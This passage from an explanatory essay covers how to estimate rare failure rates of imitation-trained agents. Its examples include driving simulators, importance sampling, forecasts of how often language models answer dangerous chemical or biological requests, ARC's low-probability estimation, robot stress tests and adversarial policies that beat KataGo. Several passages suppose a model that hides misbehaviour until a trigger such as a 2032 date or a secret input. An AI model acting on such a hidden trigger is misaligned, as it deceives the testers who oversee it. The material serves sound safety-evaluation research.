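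Two of the models, GUMP and SMART, learned by imitation without later correction. SMART was about twenty times closer than GUMP to real traffic in the distance from each vehicle to its nearest neighbor (a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.0056, compared with 0.114). But 3.13% of SMART's moving road users collided with something in simulation, compared with 4.06% of GUMP's. The recordings show collisions for only 0.56%, and if Cornelisse is right about labeling errors, most of those never happened.

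A driving model can reproduce how often cars are five or ten meters apart and still crash too often, because collisions depend on a tiny part of the distribution of distances between cars. Errors in the last half meter affect safety far more than they affect the model's score for resembling human driving.

The same researchers then tried to correct the failures directly. They used a traffic model called CAT-K to generate many possible futures, labeled the unreasonable behavior in them with written rules, and trained a second network to recognize it. During simulation, this network looks one step ahead and makes suspicious actions less probable. The correction, called CRAFT, lowered the share of CAT-K's moving road users that collided from 3.41% to 2.46%, but it also lowered the Waymo realism score from 0.7647 to 0.7189.

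The researchers attribute the lower realism score to behavior whose causes the recordings don't show, as with the car that stopped in the empty road. That is probably part of the explanation, and the corrected model matched the real distributions of speed and turning more closely than before. But the largest fall was in the part of the score that compares each vehicle's motion with the recording, and the match in distances between vehicles also got worse, so some of the drop may reflect a real loss of resemblance. Either way, a developer choosing between the two models by realism score would have picked the one that crashed more.

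### Larger models and datasets

The strongest reason to expect these problems to shrink is that imitators improve with scale. Yue and colleagues recorded more than 8,300 hours of people playing 3D games and trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether larger models and more data would make an agent respond to the screen instead of repeating its last action.

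The researchers began with a small artificial version of the brake-light problem. A network received signals for an obstacle and the brake light, along with some random noise, and had to predict whether the driver braked. The researchers then compared a state with an obstacle and the light off to a state with the light on and no obstacle. A network that had learned the real cause would predict braking only in the first state.

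Deeper networks learned this faster. A network with only one linear layer made no progress, even though a linear rule would have solved the problem. The experiment covers rare states but not novel ones. An obstacle with the light off occurs only at the beginning of each braking event, and the light on with no obstacle occurs only at the end, but both combinations were in the training data. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn the right behavior from a small share of its data.

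For the real games, the team replaced some of the recent screen images with images from other scenes in the same game, kept the record of past actions unchanged, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If a model merely repeated its last action, its predictions would hardly change. This score rose with model size and the amount of data, except when the dataset was very small. The larger models also played better, and human evaluators preferred them.

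This is good evidence that scale reduces one kind of causal confusion. But the score only measures whether the model depends on the images, and a model can depend on the wrong thing in them. A driving model that braked whenever the windshield wipers moved would also change its predictions when someone swapped the images. Because the score combines stretches of ordinary play, rare situations also have little influence on it.

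Yue and colleagues also found that prediction error falls smoothly as data grows. For their largest model, the error on held-out keypresses follows

error = 1.111 + (17/D)^0.2336

where D is the number of training frames. The error is a perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, and 1.111 is the estimated minimum. With 500 million frames, the model is about 0.018 above this minimum. Halving that excess would take about 19 times as much data. Mistakes in 1 step out of 100,000 would barely register in this average either, so the curve could look just as smooth whether or not larger models fixed them.

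A larger dataset should help with some rare states by supplying more examples. If a situation takes up 1 frame in 100,000, a dataset of 600 million frames contains about 6,000 frames of it. At 20 frames a second, that is 60 encounters of five seconds each, which might be enough to learn from. If the situation takes up 1 frame in 10 million, the same dataset contains about 60 frames of it, which is less than one full encounter. A dataset a hundred times larger would be needed to reach 60 encounters.

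Varied training data can also help. Magne and colleagues trained a game-playing model on 40,000 hours of gameplay from more than 1,000 games, then built tests to measure how well its skills transfer between games. Success in an unfamiliar game is better evidence of how a model handles novel states than success in a familiar one, but an average success rate in a new game still mostly reflects the situations common in that game.

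Yue and colleagues found that models can struggle with a rare action even when it decides the outcome. In a maze in the game *Quake*, the player has to press three red buttons to open a door. The models often missed at least one because, the team explains, a player who skips a button behaves almost exactly like one who presses it. Telling the models in words to press the red button raised their success at every model size. A larger dataset of the same kind would contain more button presses, but they would make up the same small share of the training loss.

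## How much testing it takes to estimate a rare failure rate

A developer who can't infer how an agent behaves in rare situations from its human-likeness score could measure it instead, by running the agent many times and counting the failures. This works well for common failures, but the count for rare ones is usually zero, and zero failures in 1,000 runs is consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 2 billion.

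### What a clean test proves

Suppose the agent fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, a developer who sees no failures in 1,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

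The agent from the earlier example goes wrong in 1 in 100,000 steps. Ruling out a rate that high takes 300,000 clean steps, or just over eight hours at ten steps a second. But bad steps tend to come in runs, so steps aren't independent trials. If each bad encounter lasts 50 steps, the agent meets one every 5 million steps, and the developer needs about 15 million clean steps, or 17 days.

Even this test bounds only the failure rate over all driving. To show that the agent fails in at most 1% of its encounters with the rare states, the developer needs 300 such encounters without a failure. One agent would take nearly five years of ordinary driving to have that many. A fleet of a thousand would take less than two days, but on real roads it would expose people to the failures the developer wants to rule out.

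To support the claim that a vehicle runs a red light less than once in a million daylight crossings, testers need 3 million crossings without a failure. At one crossing a minute for 12 hours a day, that takes one car more than 11 years, or 100 cars about six weeks.

The car also has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. A car that runs one light in 2 million has only a 22% chance of passing without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about one in 28 million. The test can continue after a single failure, but the upper limit on the car's failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need 4.7 million crossings in total. Strictly speaking, retraining the agent also restarts the count, because training is underspecified.

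### Aircraft software and test miles

Butler and Finelli (1993) made the classic version of this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A common requirement for aircraft control systems is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, one copy of the software would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without failing to show that it meets this requirement. Ten thousand copies running at once would still need about 34 years.

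Engineers hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the system fails only if the versions fail together. If three versions each failed independently once in 1,000 hours, all three would fail in the same hour once in a billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could establish independence at this level without the same impossible amount of testing.

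In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to test their death rate. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the car's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive.

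These totals depend heavily on the event and the size of the fleet. A thousand cars could cover the 275 million miles in about 15 months. Crashes that drivers report to the police are much more common than deaths, at about 190 per 100 million miles, so driving 1.6 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. Test driving can therefore support claims about fairly common harms, but it takes too long for rare ones, let alone a particular rare situation.

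### Missing human rates

Kalra and Paddock could set a target because police record fatal crashes and the government estimates how far people drive. Few other human failure rates have both a count of failures and an estimate of how often people faced the situation. A researcher might find reports of crashes caused by mattresses falling off trucks, but nobody counts the drivers who steered around the mattress safely.

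Measuring the human rate can take as much data as measuring the agent's. Estimating it to within 20% takes about 100 failures, because the random error in a count is roughly the square root of that count. If one driver in 10,000 presses the accelerator instead of the brake in a certain emergency, researchers would need recordings of about a million such emergencies.

To claim that an agent is no worse than people in some rare state, a developer must estimate both failure rates, and uncertainty in either makes the comparison less certain. In a novel state, there is no human rate to estimate. A claim of bounded behavior doesn't require this comparison because it uses a numerical limit, though someone still has to decide what limit is acceptable.

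### Testing in a harsher distribution

Most test miles are uneventful. *Importance sampling* replaces many of them with difficult ones and then corrects for the change. Let u(x) be the probability of situation x in normal use, t(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) the chance that the agent fails in it. Then

failure rate = Σ u(x) × f(x) = Σ t(x) × [u(x)/t(x)] × f(x)

The developer samples situations from the test distribution, multiplies each failure by its weight u(x)/t(x), and averages over all trials.

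Suppose the car ahead brakes violently on one trip in 100,000, and the agent crashes on 10% of those trips and on no others. The true crash rate is one in a million. The developer runs 1,000 simulated trips and makes the car ahead brake violently on half of them. About 50 trips end in a crash, each with a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.00002/1,000, or one in a million. An equally precise estimate would take about 50 million ordinary trips.

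Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to highway driving in *Intelligent Driving Intelligence Test for Autonomous Vehicles with Naturalistic and Adversarial Environment*. The surrounding vehicles in their simulation mostly drove as people do, but the team trained them to pick occasional moments for a hostile maneuver, such as cutting in sharply. The simulator recorded how much more likely each maneuver was than in normal traffic, so the team could convert the crashes into a crash rate for normal traffic. They report that this reduced the necessary test miles by several orders of magnitude without biasing the estimate.

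Their vehicles misbehaved only occasionally because the weights of successive choices multiply. If a test altered every vehicle's behavior at every step, nearly all runs would have a weight close to zero, and a few runs with very large weights would determine the result.

One of the method's two main sources of error is the developer's figure for how common each situation is in normal use. If drivers ahead really brake violently on one trip in 20,000, the estimate in the example is five times too low. In simulated traffic, these figures come from a model of how other people drive. Such models also imitate human behavior, and how well they match rare behavior is poorly known.

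There may also be failures that the harsher test doesn't make common. Suppose the same agent also accelerates whenever a mattress falls off the truck ahead. If none of the 1,000 trips includes a mattress, this fault adds nothing to the estimate and doesn't widen the error bars. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton explains that an ideal test distribution would make all failures more common by the same factor. A test that concentrates on a small subset of failures produces very large weights for the others. But a developer can't build the ideal distribution without already knowing where the failures are.

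Importance sampling can also find very unlikely actions in ordinary situations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) made unsafe versions of the model under test, sampled answers from them, and weighted the harmful ones. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. With plain sampling, 500 answers would have about a 5% chance of containing even one harmful answer.

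A developer could do the same with a driving agent that has a small chance of swerving at any moment. A reckless copy of the agent would take over for a few seconds at a time, and the developer would weight each run by the probability of its actions under the real policy divided by their probability under the reckless one. This works only if the agent chooses its actions at random, with probabilities the developer can read. If the agent always takes its most probable action, the developer would have to alter the situations it faces instead.

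### Extrapolating from close calls

A trial without a failure can still show how close the agent came to one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures not yet seen in testing.

Most of their tests concerned requests for help with dangerous chemicals or biological agents. A language model that refuses such a request may have a small chance of answering it on another attempt. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*, and they forecast how high it will be for the worst query in a much larger set. The procedure has five steps:

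1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, find the share of queries that score at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: log(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
5. For a deployment of n queries, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

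Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 1.1%, which is a score of about −1.5, and the fitted slope a is −3. The forecast score for the worst of 100,000 queries in use is higher by log(100)/3, or about 1.5. The resulting score corresponds to an elicitation probability of about 38%.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the logarithm of the share falls along a straight line at high scores.

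In the misuse tests that used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the misuse tests of this kind, which used between 100 and 1,000 queries, 72% did. The average error across all these tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. For comparison, the team fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test results instead of the top ten, and forecasts from that fit were too low 72% of the time. Most test queries are nowhere near a failure, so a curve fitted to all of them mainly describes ordinary cases.

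Small risks can also add up without any one query being especially dangerous. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each query once, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The same formula applies to an agent that could fail at any step.

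Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they did not test what happens when the distributions differ. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, since checking a forecast for billions of queries would cost too much. Each forecast is fitted to only ten points, so it can depend a lot on which queries happened to be in the test.

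For an agent without language, testers need a continuous measure of how close it came to failing. This could be the probability that its policy assigned to a specific bad action, such as accelerating toward a pedestrian. Wang and colleagues' driving model would provide this probability directly, because it chooses from a fixed list of movements. The measure could also be a physical margin, such as the smallest gap to another car on each trip. If the gap falls below 1 meter on 1% of trips and below half a meter on 0.1%, plotting these frequencies on a logarithmic scale and extending a straight line to a gap of zero predicts contact on about one trip in 10,000.

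The line may not stay straight down to zero. People brake hard when they get too close to another car, which should make contact rarer than the line predicts. An imitator trained on few examples of such braking may not do the same. Some failures also happen without close calls beforehand. The agent that accelerates when it sees a falling mattress could have excellent margins on every trip without one, so a forecast based on those trips would put its crash rate very low.

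### Estimates from inside the model

A developer can also inspect the calculations inside a neural network. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines *low-probability estimation* as estimating the probability that a model's output will have some property, given a precisely specified distribution of inputs, when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling. Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that wants to detect catastrophic behavior even when nobody can find an input that triggers it.

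In an example from Hilton's talk, a model might behave well until it believes the year is 2032. A tester could change the dates in its input, but other details might reveal the deception. The tester could instead randomize those details so that a tiny share of the inputs would be convincing. Using low-probability estimation, the tester could then estimate how often the model would misbehave, without having to find a convincing input.

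Wu and Hilton compared estimation methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers. A "failure" meant that the model's top choice for the next token was a specific token. They chose tokens that were the top choice between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and measured the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

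Two of their methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that made the target token more likely. Another, *quadratic logit decomposition*, worked on the list of numbers that the network computes just before its output. It split each list into two parts that were uncorrelated across the samples, then combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 real samples into more than 4 billion synthetic ones, and a sorting trick avoided checking them one by one. The estimate was the share of synthetic samples that would have produced the target token.

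Both importance-sampling methods gave better estimates than the decomposition, which beat a simple bell-curve fit. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds that more advanced sampling methods might have done better still. Wu and Hilton remain interested in using a model's internals because searching for inputs that produce a rare output can be hopeless in principle. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input, nobody could feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone could estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random.

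### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

The ranking of these methods depends partly on how researchers score them. An estimate of zero has infinite error on the scale that Wu and Hilton used, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer with a real agent couldn't make this adjustment, because they wouldn't know the true probability.

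Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that needs no such adjustment. For a true probability q and an estimate p, its basic form is

loss = ∫ from q to p of (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt

The tiny number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α determines how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low produces about the same loss as one ten times too high if α is 1.5, and nearly five times as much if α is 2.

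They reran the benchmark and added a method based on *multilevel splitting*. It treats a rare event as a series of less rare ones:

1. Choose a score that rises as failure approaches. Here it was the target token's lead over its strongest competitor, which is negative until the target wins.
2. Start with a population of samples, keep those above a certain score, and record the share that survived.
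3. Copy the survivors and vary the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a copy back below the threshold.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until the samples reach failure.
5. Multiply the recorded shares.

If a tenth of the samples survive each of six rounds, the estimated failure rate is one in a million, and a few thousand samples per round may be enough.

When the score penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, splitting did better than the decomposition on two of the three models and tied on the third. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, the decomposition did better, because it tends to overestimate. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest events. A developer deciding whether to release an agent would probably prefer a method that overestimates, since an estimate that is too low could lead them to release a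 dangerous one.

Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the network's internal numbers rather than to words, because the numbers vary smoothly. They had to fit a distribution to those numbers, and they traced some severe underestimates to errors in its tails. Testing in a driving simulator could avoid that step. The developer would save the simulation whenever the gap to another car fell below a threshold, restart it from there many times with different random choices, and continue from the runs that came closest to a crash. This requires a simulator that can restart from any saved moment, some randomness in the agent or the traffic, and a useful measure of closeness to failure.

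### ARC's plan and its critics

ARC hopes to estimate such probabilities with little or no sampling, by working out how a network transforms its inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple case in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to observe the catastrophe. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could instead measure each one separately, with about 3 million runs in total.

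The argument has the same structure as the one about aircraft software written by three separate teams. ARC answers that independence should be derived from an analysis of the model's structure, not assumed. But the conditions also have to be independent in the world. In *Low Probability Estimation*, an essay that shares its title with Hilton's talk, a former ARC researcher imagines a model that turns dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once. If each property appears in 2 prompts out of 10,000 and the three are independent, the probability of all three is 8 in a trillion. If they always appear together, it is 2 in 10,000, or 25 million times higher. Analyzing the model can't determine how often they occur together in real prompts. Ice, fog and a tired driver raise the same problem for a car, since all three are more common on winter nights.

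ARC's best results so far are for untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from a known input distribution and calculates, layer by layer, the averages of the network's internal values, how pairs of them vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve. Using as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with an error below 30%. Sampling with the same computation would nearly always have given an estimate of zero. But for average outputs of networks with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

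In 2026 ARC announced a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods. According to the announcement, existing methods break down as networks get deeper, and trained networks are difficult even when they are tiny. ARC plans to start with a random network and update the analysis at each step of training, as the network acquires structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this type and has spent very little time on input distributions known only from examples, the kind a developer usually has.

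The former ARC researcher doubts that the approach will work at all. The essay's example is estimating how often a chatbot, given ten random words, would write at least 100 words and end with a particular threat. The researcher thinks a reliable estimate is impossible because so many unlikely paths lead to that ending. ARC usually replies that its estimates only have to reflect what the model has learned about its inputs, but the researcher, who spent a year at ARC, still can't explain what that would mean.

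Agents that don't use language are easier to analyze in one respect, because researchers can specify both the inputs and the loss exactly for board games and simulated physical environments, as Wu and colleagues note. An agent that receives the positions and speeds of nearby cars from a simulator would fit this description better than one that receives camera images. But driving is closed-loop, meaning each action affects later inputs. At ten actions a second, the analysis would have to pass through the network and the simulator 600 times to cover one minute, and current methods fail on deep computations.

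### Why a low rate doesn't limit every state

Suppose an agent fails only when it sees a certain road marking, which always makes it swerve. If the marking appears on one trip in a billion, the agent's failure rate is one in a billion. If a city then paints the marking on streets that 1% of its trips use, the failure rate there rises to 1%. The original estimate was correct only for the distribution of trips before the city painted the marking.

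All the methods in this section estimate a failure rate over a specified distribution of situations. Importance sampling runs more trials in difficult situations, then reweights the results to estimate the rate in normal use. Extreme-value forecasts assume that future situations come from the same distribution as the tested ones. An analysis of a network's internals could in principle detect a failure in a state that nobody has tried, but it would still weight that failure by how common the state is in the specified distribution.

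The former ARC researcher illustrates this with an AI system that behaves well until it receives the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. Nobody knows the factors, so any test distribution written today would give them a negligible probability, and even a perfect estimate of the failure rate on that distribution would be negligible. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* acknowledges that testers can miss an input they can't construct. It suggests widening the distribution by adding noise, but warns that the dangerous inputs this produces may be highly unrealistic. For example, camera images made of random pixels almost never look like roads.

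A low overall failure rate does limit failures in a single state if the state is common enough. As with average differences, the chance of failure in that state is at most the overall rate divided by the state's share of the trials. To guarantee a failure chance below 1% in each of a million equally common states, a developer would have to show that the overall rate is below 1 in 100 million. By the rule of three, that takes 300 million trials without a failure, enough to test every state 300 times. Ten measurements with 100 possible values each describe 10²⁰ states, far too many to test one by one. A limit that holds in all of them has to come from what the developer can establish about the agent's design.

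## Stress tests that look for rare failures

In a *stress test*, a developer chooses the kinds of rare state that matter most and puts the agent into them. To get 300 encounters with a falling mattress, the developer can stage them instead of waiting for them to happen.

### Building the test

Suppose a car company claims that its car has the limits of a careful human driver. A stress test of this claim has five steps:

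1. Name the bad event. "Drives unsafely" is too vague to count, but a simulator can count how often the car hits a pedestrian.
2. List the kinds of rare state in which the event could happen, such as a child running out from behind a parked van.
3. Place the agent in many versions of each kind, with different speeds, distances and lighting.
4. Run the agent closed-loop instead of comparing its choices with a recording.
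5. Put people through the same versions, or use a good model of them, and compare the results for each kind of state separately.

The last step makes this a test of human-like limits, because a crash count alone doesn't show whether the agent has inhuman faults or any driver would have crashed in that scene. The comparison should also cover how often the bad event happens, not only how similar the movements look, since two drivers can avoid the same child in different ways.

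### Collecting rare scenes from real driving

A company with a large archive of recordings can search it for rare states. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 4,021 unusual driving scenes in 11 groups. One group covers objects on the road, including animals and furniture, so the mattress would belong there. To see how rare such scenes are, the team applied its selection method to 6.4 million miles of driving. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or around 0.03% of all the miles driven.

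A model under test receives camera images and predicts the car's path for the next five seconds. Researchers usually score these predictions by their average distance from the recorded path, which works badly in an emergency. If a scooter falls over in front of the car, the driver could reasonably swerve left or right. If the recorded car swerved right, a model that drives straight into the scooter scores better than one that swerves left, because going straight is closer to the recorded path. The recorded path also isn't always a person's, since the dataset mixes manual and autonomous driving.

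Automatic safety metrics have trouble with these scenes too. They need the position of every obstacle, which is hard to specify for a flock of birds. They also penalize leaving the road, even when that is the best way to avoid a crash.

Xu and colleagues therefore asked trained raters to judge possible paths. The raters find the moment when the car has to make a decision, and a program proposes up to 64 paths from there. After some automatic filtering, the raters choose three, at least one of them good. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses two for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. The *rater feedback score* then gives a model's path credit for being close to a rated one:

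score = rating × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)

Here r is the model's distance from the rated path divided by the distance allowed, calculated both lengthwise and sideways, with the larger result used. At about 40 kilometers per hour or more, the model's path can be up to 4 meters ahead or behind and 1 meter to either side of the rated path after three seconds without losing points. The program keeps the best score from the three rated paths, averages the scores at three and five seconds, and never gives a score below 4.

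The supplement to *WOD-E2E* reports a check in a simulator where other road users could react. The path with the best rater feedback score was also the best on closed-loop measures, such as collisions and progress, 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the path closest to the recording. This is good evidence that the raters' judgments improve on distance. But the simulated car followed a fixed path regardless of what happened, so the check was only partly closed-loop.

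Even when a score is designed for rare scenes, its average can hide a severe failure. No scene scores below 4, so if a model drove into a crowd in one of the 1,505 test scenes and earned 10 points in every other, its average would fall only about 0.004 points below 10. Because of the one-meter tolerance, a path that clips the scooter can also get the same score as one that clears it. A developer would learn more from the worst results in each group of scenes than from the overall average.

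### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can also start with a task that an agent does well and change one part of it. Robotics researchers have done this with LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks in which a robot arm follows a written instruction. The policies that control the arm learn from demonstrations.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (*LIBERO-PRO*, 2025) point out that the standard test repeats the training tasks, with the objects moved so slightly that a viewer can't see the difference. When they moved the objects further, policies that had succeeded more than 90% of the time fell to 0% on some tasks. The researchers also removed a bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up. The robot still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on air. When they put a can of soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup.

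This is another case of underspecification, because reaching for the bottle and reaching for its usual place produced the same movements in the demonstrations. A person who saw that the bottle was missing would presumably stop or look for it, so knowing what people do would not have helped predict the robot's behavior, despite its success rate of over 90%.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. The table shows success rates for four of them on the standard test and under three of the changes.

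| Policy | Standard test | New camera view | New starting pose | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% | 36.7% | 90.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 80.0% |
| pi0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 78.5% |
| pi0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 67.7% |

RIPT-VLA and UniVLA score about two percentage points apart on the standard test but 54 points apart with a new camera view. Pi0-fast, the policy with the lowest standard score, handles the new view best. A developer who chose a policy by its standard score would not have known about these differences.

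A policy can also pass a stress test for the wrong reason. Rewording the instructions reduced success less than most other changes did, but one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, coped with the rewording because it hardly used the instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave it a blank instruction, it succeeded about as often as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell to nearly zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object.

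Newer policies are much less fragile. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports on a policy that succeeded in 96.75% of standard trials and 80.03% of 10,030 changed ones, without extra training on the changes. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 98.2% of standard trials and 87.8% of changed ones. It reached 96.2% with new starting poses, the change that had cut pi0 to 6.6%. But it still failed about seven times as often under the changes as on the standard test, and new camera views and large rearrangements remain a problem.

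These tests use too few trials to establish very low failure rates. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) sensibly reports results separately for each combination of task group and change, using 200 trials per combination. Even if all 200 succeeded, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate.

Some changes to a scene require a different action rather than the same action under new conditions. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) show a robot a video of a person doing a task, then give it a scene that differs from the video. Nine models performed about equally well when the objects were in new places or looked different. Their performance collapsed when they had to reach the same goal with another kind of object, such as filling a cup from a tap instead of a teapot. People usually find such substitutions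 obvious, so the results count against assuming that a good imitator will do what a person would in a new situation.

### Unfamiliar traffic

In a driving test, researchers can change how the other drivers behave. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested driving programs on 1,000 recorded scenes with a lot of interaction between road users and another 1,000 chosen at random. They ran each program with eight kinds of traffic, including aggressive drivers, cautious drivers and recorded vehicles that couldn't react. A run scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or failed to reach its goal. Otherwise it could earn up to 100 points for comfort and good lane position.

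One of the programs was the cloned traffic model SMART, which had won Waymo's 2024 realism competition. It averaged 43 to 50 points in the random scenes, depending on the traffic, and 21 to 38 in the interactive ones. Winning a contest in human-like behavior didn't make it a reliable driver in difficult traffic. But the researchers used a small version of SMART, and some of its low scores may reflect a failure to reach the goal, since the model was designed to predict traffic, not to take one car to a destination.

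Another program, which had learned to drive among copies of itself, did better than SMART in the interactive scenes with every kind of traffic. But it scored 60 points among those copies and between 39 and 58 among other drivers, so a test that used only the traffic from its training would have overestimated how well it drives.

### Letting an opponent search for failures

A list of rare states contains only what someone thought to include. In an *adversarial search*, an optimizer looks for states in which the agent fails. In the best-known example, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) attacked KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. KataGo learned by playing against itself instead of copying people, so the attack is evidence about strong average performance in general, not about human-likeness.

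The team trained an opponent, called the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could find out what KataGo's network would play in any position but couldn't see its internal numbers. It practiced first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones.

The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, which means without looking ahead. The team then added a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. By the rule of three, this adversary's chance of winning was below 0.3%. But a new adversary trained against the repaired program won all 1,048 games.

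The second adversary won 95.7% of games even when the repaired KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The adversary let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

Human amateurs can beat this adversary, but a Go expert on the team learned its strategy by studying the games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Many Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. KataGo's strong average play did not limit how badly it could play.

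Repairing the weakness proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

- KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. A new adversary still won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, using an unrelated trick and 6% as much computation as KataGo's own training.
- The researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries, but a newly trained one won 81% of games with less than 5% of the program's training computation.
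- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another type, and ring attacks beat that program too.

All these percentages depend on how much the defending program searches, and more search usually helps it. Still, the defended programs mostly learned to resist attacks they had already met, and the new attacks were often variations that a human would stop just as easily.

Such a search needs a measure that rises before the agent fails. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models that predict the next move in a board game, and counts an illegal move as a failure. The attacker always picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. An attacker that moves at random serves as a baseline. Other searches don't train an opponent. For example, MADRID, described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025),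 looks directly for difficult settings.

In *CCFM*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) pick the nearby vehicle best placed to cause a crash and steer it toward a chosen type of collision. They produced collisions in up to 46.4% of scenes from one dataset and 83.1% from another. These figures measure how well the search works, not how dangerous the tested driving software is, because an attentive human driver might have been hit in many of the same scenes.

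The opponent's behavior can also be unrealistic. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, compared two existing crash generators with real crashes. Real drivers tended to brake harder as the collision approached, but the generated vehicles mostly kept accelerating. Their own generator bases the timing of its vehicles' reactions on human reactions in reconstructed crashes, so a car that fails against those vehicles is more likely to have a fault that matters on a real road.

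### What people do in the same emergencies

Some researchers stage emergencies in driving simulators to see how people handle them. In *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025), participants drive at 80 to 120 kilometers per hour until a car 20 meters away suddenly cuts in. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a test in which people supervise an automated car that fails without alerting them and heads toward a motorcycle. The researchers changed the motorcycle's position between trials so participants could not learn where to look.

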